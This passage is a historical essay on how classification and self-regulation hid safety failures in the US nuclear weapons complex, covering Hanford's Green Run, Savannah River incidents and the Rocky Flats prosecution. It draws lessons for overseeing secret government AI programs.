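# Secrecy and Self-Regulation in the US Nuclear Weapons Complex, and What They Imply for Classified or Nationalized AI

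## The weapons complex, its secrecy rules and its self-regulation

The US nuclear weapons complex is the network of government-owned factories, laboratories and test sites that designed, built and tested the country's nuclear warheads. For about four decades after the Second World War, the federal agencies that ran the complex also wrote and enforced its safety rules, largely out of public sight. In *Complex Cleanup* (1991), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of Congress, reported evidence of contamination at most, if not all, of the weapons sites.

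That history now figures in debates about whether a secret government AI program would hide its safety failures, as the weapons complex did. The debates concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A secrecy rule would probably cover a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as well as the research behind them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some proposals already borrow from nuclear law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the Atomic Energy Act a "reasonable precedent" for classifying AI research, which means restricting it by law to people with government clearance and a need to know it.

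### The sites and their operators

The US Army began the nuclear weapons program in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. Congress then gave it to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over in 1947. *Linking Legacies* (1997), the Department of Energy (DOE)'s account of weapons production and its waste, traces the later changes. Congress abolished the AEC in 1975, and the weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which DOE absorbed in 1977. By 1991 the complex had 14 main facilities in 13 states, with more than 100,000 employees on 3,350 square miles of land.

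Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Its reactors turned a small part of their uranium fuel into plutonium, which operators then separated chemically from the rest of the spent fuel. They did this in huge concrete rooms called canyons, where the radiation was so intense that they used remote manipulators for all the work. The process left large volumes of highly radioactive waste. Workers built Hanford's first reactor in less than a year, and it supplied the plutonium for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The site covers about 360,000 acres. When the Office of Technology Assessment described it, about 140,000 people lived in the nearby towns downstream on the Columbia River.

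The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado shaped plutonium into bomb cores, which official documents often call "triggers". Plutonium metal can ignite in air and is dangerous to inhale, so workers handled it through rubber gloves fixed in the walls of sealed boxes. The plant was much smaller than Hanford and much closer to a city. Downtown Denver was within 16 miles, and about 80,000 people lived within three miles.

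The other sites that matter most to this history are these:

- Savannah River, in South Carolina, made plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads, and had five production reactors, by the National Academies' count.
- Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium and made uranium parts.
- Fernald, in Ohio, made uranium metal.
- Pantex, in Texas, did the final assembly of warheads.
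- Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed weapons.

The government owned these sites, but a contractor, usually a private company, staffed and ran each one under the direction of the AEC and later DOE. Du Pont ran Savannah River until 1989. Rockwell ran Rocky Flats until the same year, when the FBI raided the plant and DOE replaced the company.

### The Atomic Energy Acts and Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made it the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that produced them except small research facilities. *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses civilian reactors, calls this a virtual government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the first act and opened civilian nuclear power to private companies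 under license, but left weapons production with the government.

The 1946 Act also created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to generate power. The 1954 version explicitly added weapon design. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, of December 1945, was narrower and would have left basic science free, restricting only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet espionage in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control.

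Under the executive orders that govern most US secrets, information becomes classified only when an authorized official decides that it meets the standard. Specialists call Restricted Data "born classified" because information that fits the statutory definition is secret from the moment someone produces it. The government doesn't have to own the information, so a private researcher who works out something within the definition has produced Restricted Data. It stays secret unless the government decides to declassify it.

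Under the current statute, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, information leaves the category only when the responsible agency finds that publishing it poses no "undue risk" to defense and security. For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree, and the President settles any dispute. The statute calls for continuous review of what can be released and declares a policy of encouraging scientific exchange. In practice, review was slower. DOE studied its classification policy in 1992, and its own security director called the study the first fundamental review since the 1946 Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which later published the study.

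The 1946 definition of Restricted Data contained no exception for health or safety information. On a literal reading, a measurement of a plutonium plant's stack emissions could count as data on the production of fissionable material, at least if it helped a reader work out how much plutonium the plant had made. The penalties suggest that Congress feared deliberate disclosure more than safety violations. Passing Restricted Data to others with intent to injure the United States could bring a death sentence, while a willful breach of an AEC safety regulation, without such intent, carried at most a $5,000 fine and two years in prison.

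The Manhattan Project also kept secrets from its own workers, giving each only the information that the job required, a practice called compartmentalization. Quist reports an allegation that this practice nearly caused a criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction, at the wartime uranium plant in Oak Ridge. If the allegation is true, secrecy could create new hazards in addition to hiding existing ones.

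### Operator and regulator

Self-regulation means that the body running a hazardous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. In the weapons complex, it arose because Congress gave several powers to one agency.

At least once a year, the President set how much fissionable material to make and consented to bomb production, and the AEC assigned the resulting work to its sites. The AEC also wrote the safety rules. The 1946 Act let it issue whatever standards it thought "necessary or desirable" to protect health and limit danger to life and property, and the U.S. Code still contains a similar power. *Regulation of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (DiNunno, 2002) points out that Congress authorized these rules but did not at first require them. Early safety practice came largely from the chemical and petroleum companies that built and ran the plants.

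Part of a contractor's pay could be an award fee, which rose or fell with the agency's rating of the contractor's work. DOE eventually changed its award fees so that contractors would give proper weight to environment, safety and health, according to *Managing the Environmental Cleanup of DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1991), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The change suggests that the older fees had not rewarded safety enough.

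The government also carried much of the contractor's risk. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 amendment, allows the United States to pay part of the public's damages from a nuclear accident and to limit what the responsible parties owe. According to DiNunno, Congress did not make this protection, called indemnity, conditional on compliance with DOE's safety requirements until 1988. Before then, a contractor that ignored a safety rule could lose a fee or a contract, but it did not risk losing its indemnity under that statute.

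The AEC also judged whether its contractors complied. Every production contract had to require the contractor to report to the AEC, allow frequent AEC inspections and follow AEC safety and security rules. These obligations were real, and on paper they resemble what an outside regulator would demand. But the inspectors worked for the agency that had to deliver the plutonium, so a finding serious enough to stop a plant would have reduced their own employer's output.

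The 1954 Act introduced licenses for civilian nuclear plants, but Congress exempted facilities that contractors built or ran for the AEC. The U.S. Code (2010) preserves the exemption. The High Country News article *Workers need protection* described DOE as the only federal agency exempt from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the national workplace safety regulator. DOE and its contractors were supposed to apply OSHA's standards to themselves.

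Current law still gives the Secretary of Energy a double role as "operator and regulator" of the defense nuclear facilities, a statutory description quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a DOE presentation. The Safety Board, an independent body Congress created in 1988, can advise the Secretary but cannot order DOE to act.

According to *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, in Resources, officials thought total self-regulation was necessary because of the urgency and nature of weapons work. DiNunno, a former member of the Safety Board, accepts that the complex regulated itself but denies that this meant a lack of safety. He notes that DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew their radiation limits from the same federal guidance, and he calls DOE's record over the previous decade remarkably good. But the states, the courts and the Safety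 Board had started to press DOE before that decade began, so the record is weak evidence of how the agency behaved without outside pressure.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002) takes the other side, finding an "inherent conflict of interest" in self-regulation and noting that Britain, France, Switzerland and Belgium used external regulators for comparable government science facilities. Those facilities were laboratories, though, so the comparison does not show what would work for a weapons plant. Contamination also had causes besides self-regulation. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that many of the complex's problems resembled those at private industrial sites, which had released toxic waste without the protection of nuclear secrecy laws.

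### Three ways of keeping information back

In 1989, Secretary of Energy James Watkins blamed a "40-year culture cloaked in secrecy" for the department's environmental problems. Saying that secrecy hid the weapons complex's failures is imprecise, because the word covers at least three different things.

Formal classification is the most obvious form of secrecy. If a document contained Restricted Data, people without clearance could not lawfully read it, and an employee who passed it on to them risked prison. The remedy is to declassify the document or to send in an inspector who has clearance and does not answer to the program.

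Unclassified records could also go unpublished. The Office of Technology Assessment found that DOE had historically avoided telling the public about releases from the plants and their possible health effects. An agency can do this without a secrecy law by not announcing what it knows, and declassification does not help if the documents were never classified. A duty to publish helps, as does a lawsuit that forces the agency to disclose them.

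Finally, there may be no outsider with a right to ask questions, and the remedy for that is a regulator with a legal right of entry. For most of the period, no outside licensing body or workplace regulator had authority over the weapons plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency gained firm authority only after court rulings such as *LEAF v. Hodel* in 1984. Congress was a partial exception. The 1946 Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had to report its recommendations to both chambers, but the Act did not require it to publish what it learned about safety.

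The three overlapped in practice. A habit of classification probably made it easier to keep unclassified papers in-house, and an agency without an outside regulator had less reason to collect awkward figures. Some information never existed in usable form, so later disclosure could not supply it. For example, much of the radioactive waste buried across the complex had no adequate record of its location or contents.

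### Units of radiation and the five claims

The evidence often uses two units, the curie and the rem. A curie is the amount of radioactivity in a material in which 37 billion atoms decay every second, roughly the activity of a gram of radium. The rem measures the dose of radiation that a person's body absorbs, adjusted for how much damage that type of radiation does. It is the absorbed energy in rads (one rad is 0.01 joule per kilogram of tissue) multiplied by a weighting factor, which is 1 for gamma rays and, in current practice, 20 for the alpha particles that plutonium emits. An average US resident receives about 0.6 rem a year, roughly half of it from natural sources. Curies do not convert directly into rems, because the dose depends on how much of the material reaches people. A small release that gets into milk or drinking water may do more harm than a large one that blows over empty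 desert.

The argument from the weapons complex to AI rests on five claims. Each needs a separate test because someone could accept the first two and reject the rest.

1. Serious failures occurred. Widespread contamination is well established. Harm to people living near the plants is harder to show, and in 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment called it plausible but unproven.
2. The agencies or their contractors concealed the failures. This requires evidence that they knew of a problem and kept it back. Ignorance would be a failing of another kind.
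3. Classification, self-regulation or both did the concealing. If self-regulation did most of it, an open program that polices itself could go wrong in the same way, and a classified program with strong outside inspectors might not.
4. Outside oversight exposed the failures and then reduced them. Exposure is the easier half to document. Much of the complex stopped production in the late 1980s and never restarted after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so a better safety record afterwards may partly reflect idle plants.
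5. The same would hold for a secret AI program. Plutonium left traces in soil and water that a state health department could sample from outside the fence. A failure inside a classified AI laboratory might leave nothing comparable for outsiders to find.

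## What declassified records show about why information was withheld

Most of the evidence about officials' motives comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). President Clinton created it in January 1994, after news reports about government-funded experiments that had exposed people to radiation. The committee gathered hundreds of thousands of pages and released a 925-page final report in October 1995, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

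The documents that ACHRE and others obtained point to three reasons why the public did not learn about hazards in the weapons complex. Officials withheld some information to protect weapons secrets, including methods of spying on other countries' weapons programs, and other information to protect the agency from embarrassment or lawsuits. Some reports also never reached an official senior enough to make a decision about them.

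### The 1947 instruction on human experiments

The plainest statement of a motive for withholding information is in a short memo of April 17, 1947, when the AEC was less than four months old. Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr., an Army engineer writing for the AEC, told H. A. Fidler, a declassification official at Oak Ridge, to release no document that referred to experiments on people and might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". *U.S. AEC document* (Valtin, 2012) reproduces the full text. Haywood wanted such documents marked "secret", and he asked Fidler to upgrade three of them from "restricted", then a lower grade, and to check whether copies had already reached the Commerce Department or anyone else outside the project. The memo exempted papers on medical treatment with radioactive materials.

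Haywood gave no national security reason, yet officials maintained for decades that secrecy about such tests served only national security, according to the Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). Others shared the colonel's view. In the same year as Haywood's statement, Robert Stone, a doctor in San Francisco, asked the AEC to declassify his research. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, replied that its medical review board wanted reports on human experiments to stay classified unless the experimenter was also the subject. In his explanation, quoted in the Spokesman-Review, Wilson mentioned "medical ethics and legal rights".

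One report's history shows the motive more clearly than the memo does. Manhattan Project doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. He thought the declassification rules already allowed everything in it. An AEC declassification officer disagreed in a February 1947 document that ACHRE quotes, noting that the report did not mention the patients' consent and warning of a "devastating lawsuit". The chief of the AEC's Medical Division gave legal risk as the main reason for refusal, adding that outsiders had no plutonium to experiment with and so did not need the paper.

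The AEC restricted the report on March 31. In July the heads of two research divisions at Argonne National Laboratory argued that releasing it would not harm the national interest, but the AEC refused again because the patients had not received the plutonium as treatment. Qualified reviewers had thus twice found no security objection, and the officials who blocked the report gave other reasons in writing. The decision also hindered safety research. A fuller account of the injections, written in 1950, was not publicly available until 1971, although widely used procedures for protecting plutonium workers were based on its data.

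Public relations and insurance staff routinely reviewed medical papers before declassification until at least April 1949, according to ACHRE. In one case, scientific reviewers recommended releasing a study of uranium exposure, but a public relations official objected that it mentioned the hospitalization of staff and might affect lawsuits. The AEC restricted the study, the Deseret News reported in *Smoking Gun Targets Radiation Tests* (1994). The staff did not object to every paper. In February 1948, the insurance branch thought one might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees, but could not predict that publishing it would do the AEC unjustified harm. ACHRE also found that classification guidelines called for protecting the government's "prestige". At the same time, AEC officials were telling the public that only national security justified secrecy.

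The memo's scope was narrow, however. Fidler wrote in May 1947 that his staff had been applying it to routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures. Another officer, Colonel Cooney, told them it covered only experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body. It is therefore not direct evidence of why the AEC withheld figures on factory emissions, buried waste or reactor accidents.

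This evidence also comes from an early period. From 1951, executive orders limited classification to national security matters, and ACHRE found very few later cases in which the government classified the existence of human radiation research. But informal secrecy continued. Around 1950, participants in discussions of defense-related medical research were told that the information was unclassified but that they should keep it from the press anyway. In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

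ACHRE cautioned that some officials may have believed a hostile public reaction would endanger national security by weakening support for the weapons program. If so, they were more sincere than they appear in the memo. But that belief would justify classifying almost any embarrassing fact, and outsiders would have no way to check the judgment.

### The Green Run

On December 2 and 3, 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released a large amount of radioactive gas over southeast Washington and Oregon. The operation was called the Green Run because it used "green" spent fuel, which had cooled for only a short time.

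Its purpose was to help the Air Force find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb that August. Earlier flights had tried to track Hanford's ordinary emissions but lost them within two miles, because the plant's pollution controls removed too much of the radioactivity. On October 25 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which then ran Hanford, agreed to create a stronger source, according to ACHRE.

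For the Green Run, Hanford's operators increased the release of radioactive iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, by shortening the fuel's cooling time and leaving off the scrubbers. By 1949 Hanford commonly let spent fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, but this time the operators waited only 16. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about a quarter of it remained, compared with about one part in 2,400 after 90 days. The scrubbers were devices that normally removed an estimated 90 percent of the radioactive iodine from the exhaust.

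The AEC's test report of May 1950 recorded a release of about 7,800 curies of iodine-131 and 20,000 curies of xenon, a less hazardous gas. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), the iodine release was about twice what the planners had predicted. In 1992 Maurice Robkin, who worked on a study of past radiation doses around Hanford, recalculated the iodine release as about 11,000 curies.

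Bad weather kept the gas over the local area for several days until a storm dispersed it, and much more of it settled near the plant than anyone had expected. Accounts differ on who chose to go ahead with the test. Jack Healy, a radiation safety specialist at Hanford, recalled making the decision without pressure from the Air Force, but a contractor official told GAO that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had decided. Despite the weather, an aircraft detected the gas more than 100 miles away. Radioactivity on vegetation reached as much as 400 times the permanent concentration then permitted, and iodine in animal thyroids reached about 80 times the limit. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but reported that the plant's radiation safety staff would resist a repeat.

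Nobody warned the neighbors, so they could not choose to stay indoors or change what they ate, and nobody told them what had happened for almost four decades. The planners could not have assessed the risk from milk because they did not know that milk from cows on contaminated pasture was the main route by which radioactive iodine reached people, especially children. ACHRE later judged the probable health effects too small to distinguish from disease with other causes. Hanford's routine operations had released far more radioactive iodine, nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947, and nobody told the people downwind about those releases either.

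The Air Force had a good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, since a Soviet official who learned of the method could have taken countermeasures. ACHRE accepted that reason but distinguished secrecy about the purpose of a release from secrecy about the risk to people. Before many atomic bomb tests, the government warned the public of a hazardous activity while keeping the bomb's design secret. A similar warning might have been possible at Hanford, although even a vague one could have drawn foreign attention, and ACHRE said it was not equipped to settle the question. The test's intelligence value is also doubtful, since the Air Force's own classified histories of its atomic intelligence work do not mention it.

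### Livestock, fish and a pamphlet

Other Hanford records show security and public relations motives in the same decision. In 1946 the plant's scientists wanted to know whether iodine was building up in nearby farm animals. The biologist Karl Herde later described how two security agents took him around local farms and introduced him as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be testing an instrument that measured animals' general health, and held it over their thyroids while the agents distracted the owners. Herde explained the deception by saying that news of a regional iodine problem would have had a "tremendous public relations impact", and that other radioactive materials in the animals were of possible significance for national defense.

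In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing because of contamination. He and others worried about the public reaction. Contamination figures were also a security concern because they might have allowed someone to work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. For both reasons, according to ACHRE, Hanford published no measurements and gave no public warning about the fish until many years later. The production figure was a real secret, but protecting it did not obviously rule out a warning without numbers.

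The AEC had already made one such compromise, over a pamphlet on radioactive waste that it drafted in 1948. The Department of Defense objected that any description of Hanford's pollution controls might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The AEC released the pamphlet in 1949 without specific figures, hoping to calm "possible latent hysteria". It decided to do this 18 days before the meeting that planned the Green Run.

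Officials at Hanford seem to have withheld some information without relying on a security argument. In December 1989 The Washington Post described a Senate staff study of the plant's emission of billions of radioactive particles each month. According to records in the study, officials did not warn workers and nearby residents because "nothing was to be gained".

### How outsiders obtained the Hanford records

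In February 1986, DOE responded to requests from activists by releasing about 19,000 pages on Hanford's early operations. ACHRE recounts that reporters and citizens found references in them to a test called the "Green Run". The report on the test was still classified, but the government declassified most of it in 1989 after people filed requests and appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

When GAO reviewed the case in 1993, the Air Force was still withholding several passages from the public. GAO's staff read them and reported publicly, without revealing the contents, that they found no sign the test had been a trial of a radiation weapon or an experiment on people. This is a small example of what a cleared reviewer from outside a program can do.

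The discovery led Senator John Glenn to ask GAO whether there had been other secret releases, and GAO documented 12. Further work by DOE and the Department of Defense raised the total to several hundred, including nearly 250 at Los Alamos, where researchers had used radioactive lanthanum to test bomb components. GAO had missed most of them, which suggests that even an official auditor struggled to reconstruct events from scattered files.

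A request under the Act works best when the requester knows what to ask for. *Savannah River* (Alvarez, 2022) describes how retired insiders helped activists request records about that plant. In November 1980 Robert Alvarez, then an activist, met former health physicists from the weapons complex, who explained that Du Pont had kept the same detailed reporting system since the early 1950s. This let the activists specify the records they wanted. DOE took a couple of years to answer. The activists eventually obtained about 14,000 entries on spills, equipment failures and worker exposures at the plant's waste tanks, and published a study of them in 1986, which the research institute IEER (2012) has posted online. In the study, the activists also complained that DOE and Du Pont were still withholding technical monthly reports and more detailed measurements of exposure and contamination.

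### Savannah River's list of reactor incidents

In 1985 G. C. Ridgely, a Du Pont supervisor, listed the 30 "reactor incidents of greatest significance" at Savannah River since 1957. *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* (Physics Today, November 1988) describes some of them. In 1960 operators restarting a reactor let its power rise more than 12 times faster than was considered safe. In 1970 two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. Ridgely attributed many of the incidents to "gross procedural violations".

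The list became public at a congressional hearing on September 30, 1988. Alvarez, by then an investigator for Senator Glenn's committee, says someone slipped him a copy after an interview with DOE safety experts. The *New York Times* followed with months of front-page stories about the weapons plants. DOE officials admitted that the department and its predecessors had withheld reports of serious accidents from the public. Some senior officials had apparently not known about the accidents either. Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, did not recall hearing of many of them.

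Forrest Remick, vice chairman of the plant's reactor safety advisory committee, denied that there had been a cover-up. He wrote in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* (Remick, 1988) that Du Pont had sent DOE daily, monthly and semiannual reports that covered such incidents. He said plant staff had prepared the list of 30 incidents because his committee wanted them to learn from experience, and had presented it to the committee in 1986 and later to a National Academy of Sciences panel. He added that none of the incidents had caused a radiation injury. Remick was defending a plant he had helped oversee, but his account of who received the list is specific. Du Pont also said it had notified the regional federal offices.

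Both accounts can be true if the reports reached DOE's local office and went no further. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) supports this explanation. It found that staff at Savannah River had reported only 39 percent of significant reactor events to DOE headquarters under the department's reporting rules. Contractor employees left out events they personally considered insignificant, and DOE's local office had no written procedure for checking the contractor's internal reports against the department's requirements.

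In August 1988, operators restarting the plant's P reactor found that the point at which the chain reaction began differed from the engineers' prediction by about one and a half times the largest discrepancy they had ever seen. They told their supervisor and carried on without resolving it. *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (Peach, 1988), GAO's testimony at the September hearing, reports that nobody alerted Du Pont's management or DOE. The prediction was wrong because the engineers had forgotten that tritium in the reactor would decay during a four-month shutdown. The error put no one in danger, but the chairman of DOE's nuclear safety advisory committee learned of the problem from a newspaper reporter, a week after DOE did.

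Secrecy law did not directly cause these failures, because declassifying every document at the plant would not have told headquarters about an event that an operator had decided not to report. But secrecy may have contributed indirectly. Physics Today blamed an "obsession with secrecy" for restricting the flow of information even inside the defense agencies, and Remick conceded that security restrictions were one reason the reactors had fallen behind outside practice. DOE's remedy was managerial. From December 1990, its Savannah River office required DOE staff to help review the contractor's incident reports, as GAO later recorded.

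### The 1992 study and the openness program

DOE's 1992 study of its classification policy examined the purpose of classifying nuclear weapons information, the problems with the existing system and ways to improve it. Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, thinks it may be the most thoughtful and self-critical assessment of the subject by any agency. He writes in *A Look Back at Secrecy Reform* (Aftergood, 2010) that the study laid the foundation for a more detailed review in 1995, which revised particular classification rules.

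The openness program of the following years made older secrets public. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. She also ordered a search for records of human radiation experiments. In January 1996 the Department of Energy published a list of every declassification decision it and its predecessors had made since 1946. The department argued that openness also had security benefits, because international inspectors could not enter nuclear facilities unless the government declassified some information about them. In a reply to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the White House said it had also changed rules that kept documents secret for many years longer than necessary.

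The program did not end nuclear secrecy, and there were good reasons to keep some of it. An old warhead design would do little for an advanced nuclear power but could still help a country or group build its first bomb. Intelligence methods can also stay useful for decades, and the Air Force gave this reason for withholding parts of the Green Run report. ACHRE accepted that some secrecy had been justified in many of the cases it studied, but it criticized officials for rarely planning for when those reasons would expire. The Tolman Committee, which advised the Manhattan Project on declassification in 1945, had expected most of the benefit of secrecy to last for years rather than decades, but in practice information that began as secret often stayed secret.

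Disclosure did not quickly restore trust. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Responsible Openness* found that decades of secrecy had made people suspicious of DOE, and that DOE's continuing failures to provide complete and timely information made them more suspicious.

### Gaps in the files

The surviving records don't reliably show how common each motive was. DOE could find only fragments of the files of the insurance and declassification branches, which had screened medical papers in the 1940s. It had also purged the AEC Intelligence Division's files in the 1970s and as late as 1989. According to ACHRE, those files probably covered intentional releases and secrecy policy. The committee thought routine disposal accounted for most of the losses, but the papers documenting the destruction were often missing too.

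It is also unclear why a Navy radiation laboratory in San Francisco lost most of its records. Gabrielle Hecht, a Stanford professor who has studied the site, said in the San Francisco Public Press article *Destroyed Records, Dying Witnesses Consign San Francisco Radiation Lab to Obscurity* that a deliberate cover-up and a hurried closure were both plausible explanations.

The released documents may make embarrassment look like a more common motive for secrecy than it was. Activists, reporters and congressional staff asked for papers about accidents and experiments, and the government was more likely to release papers that no longer contained a weapon secret. The loss of the insurance files could bias the record in the opposite direction, since officials were likely to have written about lawsuits in them.

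Even a surviving file may not give the whole reason for a decision. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum in Utah, in 65 tests of radiological weapons. A briefing memo for President Truman warned of "an adverse public reaction" if people learned of the tests too early. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no document that explicitly argued that revealing the program's general outline would harm national security. The only hint of that argument was the classification markings on the papers. An official who had a security reason could stamp the page without writing the reason down.

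## Rocky Flats in the criminal and civil courts

Declassified files contain only what officials wrote down and kept. At Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that shaped plutonium for warheads, investigators could also search buildings, seize current records and question employees under oath. The criminal case ended without a trial in 1992, when Rockwell, the contractor that operated the plant, pleaded guilty. A lawsuit by the plant's neighbors reached a jury, but the parties did not settle it until 2016.

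### Two fires and a yard of leaking drums

Two serious plutonium fires began in gloveboxes at the plant while its first contractor, Dow Chemical, ran it. The first, on September 11, 1957, burned through filters that were supposed to keep plutonium out of the exhaust air. Young (2026), in *FBI raids the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in 1989*, writes that smoke from this fire probably reached downtown Denver. The second, on May 11, 1969, destroyed significant parts of the plant, and the AEC published a report on it six months later.

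A third source of contamination was an outdoor yard at the plant's southeast corner, where Dow kept drums of plutonium-contaminated cutting oil from 1958 to 1968. The first known leak dates from 1964.

After the 1969 fire, Edward Martell, a radiochemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, asked plant officials to test the soil outside the fence. They declined, so he and a colleague, Stuart Poet, took samples themselves. In early 1970 a group of Colorado scientists published the results, which showed plutonium at up to 300 times the expected level. AEC officials then acknowledged that tiny quantities had leaked. They said the leakage was well within safety limits and did not threaten the million people in and around Denver, according to *Plutonium Leak* (1970), a Reuters dispatch in The Press.

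That same week, scientists from the AEC's own Health and Safety Laboratory were collecting soil at 33 sites up to 40 miles from the plant. Their report, *Plutonium in Soil Around the Rocky Flats Plant* (1970), confirmed that plutonium from the plant had spread. At the plant's eastern edge they measured about 2,000 millicuries per square kilometer, compared with an estimated 1.5 from nuclear test fallout. They put the amount on land outside AEC control at 2.6 curies, not counting fainter traces farther away. That was nearly 70 times the total release of 0.038 curies that monitors in the plant's exhaust stack had recorded from 1953 through 1968.

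The laboratory's scientists also worked out where the plutonium had come from. The 1969 fire, which had prompted Martell's search, was probably not the source. They ruled it out because the wind that day had blown in almost the opposite direction from the contamination. Some of the plutonium was also 13 centimeters deep, which made such a recent source less likely. Smoke particles from the 1957 fire would have been too fine to fall so close to the plant. The drums fitted the pattern much better, because their oil had soaked into coarse, sandy ground, and strong west winds had picked up the grains and dropped them a short distance to the east.

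Martell did not need a clearance to sample soil, and the AEC published its confirmation of his findings and sold copies for three dollars. But officials did not acknowledge that plutonium had escaped until the leak was about six years old, and outsiders had already measured it. There is less evidence that the plant hid other large accidents. The *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (1992) from a later state study reports that researchers reviewed the plant's industrial safety files and found no previously unknown accidents that seemed likely to have caused a large release beyond the plant boundary.

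### The investigation and the raid

Rocky Flats also produced solvents, acids, sewage and other ordinary industrial waste, and most of the criminal case concerned how Rockwell handled it. The main law was the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which took effect in November 1980 and requires a permit to store, treat or dispose of hazardous waste.

The *Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2* (1992), written by the grand jurors who later investigated the plant, describes how DOE resisted this law in stages. In 1983 its general counsel argued that weapons plants were completely exempt. After a court rejected that view in 1984, DOE claimed an exemption for mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. By 1987 it had conceded that point too, but lawyers at the plant argued that the law did not cover "residues", meaning waste that Rockwell was supposedly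 keeping to recover the plutonium in it. A federal judge rejected that argument in 1990.

In July 1986 DOE accepted some outside regulation in an agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Colorado. An internal DOE memo from that month presented the agreement as a convenient distraction from "how really bad the site is". The memo became public at a congressional hearing in 1987 and helped trigger the FBI investigation, according to *Rocky Flats Raid and Closure*, in A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado. Jim Stone, a former employee, had also given documents to the FBI.

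Jon Lipsky of the FBI and William Smith of the EPA led the inquiry. According to the grand jurors, the FBI based its decision to search the plant mainly on a permit application and other papers that DOE and Rockwell had already sent to the Colorado Department of Health. In October 1988 the two agents told Mike Norton, the chief federal prosecutor in Colorado, that they wanted to raid the plant. He authorized them to keep investigating and to watch the plant from the air, as Calhoun recounts in *Wake-up Call*. That December, FBI aircraft flew over it at night with infrared cameras.

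On June 6, 1989, plant officials were expecting an FBI briefing on environmental terrorism, but the briefing was a pretext, and Lipsky arrived with a search warrant. About 75 agents took part that day. Over the next 18 days, more than 120 investigators searched 31 buildings and collected thousands of documents. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that agents also searched the DOE office in Albuquerque that supervised the plant.

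The raid may not have been a complete surprise. The Justice Department had insisted on telling DOE about it beforehand, according to AlterNet's *The Change Agent* (2005), and DOE's top official at the plant had moved to Washington two months earlier. A Rockwell spokesman said the company had not expected the raid.

### What the evidence bore out

To obtain the warrant, Lipsky had sworn a 116-page affidavit setting out the evidence. A magistrate unsealed it within days, after a Denver newspaper challenged the secrecy, according to the Deseret News' *FBI Spies Report Illegal Burning and Dumping at Rocky Flats*. Calhoun instead attributes the unsealing to an instruction from the Attorney General, Dick Thornburgh. The main allegations had different outcomes:

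| Allegation in the affidavit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rockwell burned hazardous waste at night in December 1988, in an incinerator that was supposed to be shut down | Prosecutors concluded that it had not; Lipsky disagreed |
| Rockwell burned hazardous waste in an incinerator meant only for recovering plutonium | Prosecutors agreed, but brought no charge because DOE had endorsed the practice |
| Chemicals flowed into creeks that fed public water supplies | Rockwell pleaded guilty to illegal discharges and to spraying that caused runoff |
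| Rockwell used a waste pond after the EPA refused permission | Rockwell pleaded guilty to treating and storing waste in a closed pond |
| Rockwell stored waste improperly | Rockwell pleaded guilty to illegal storage |
| The plant falsely told regulators that it was following the rules | No charge, although the grand jurors believed that managers had signed false statements |

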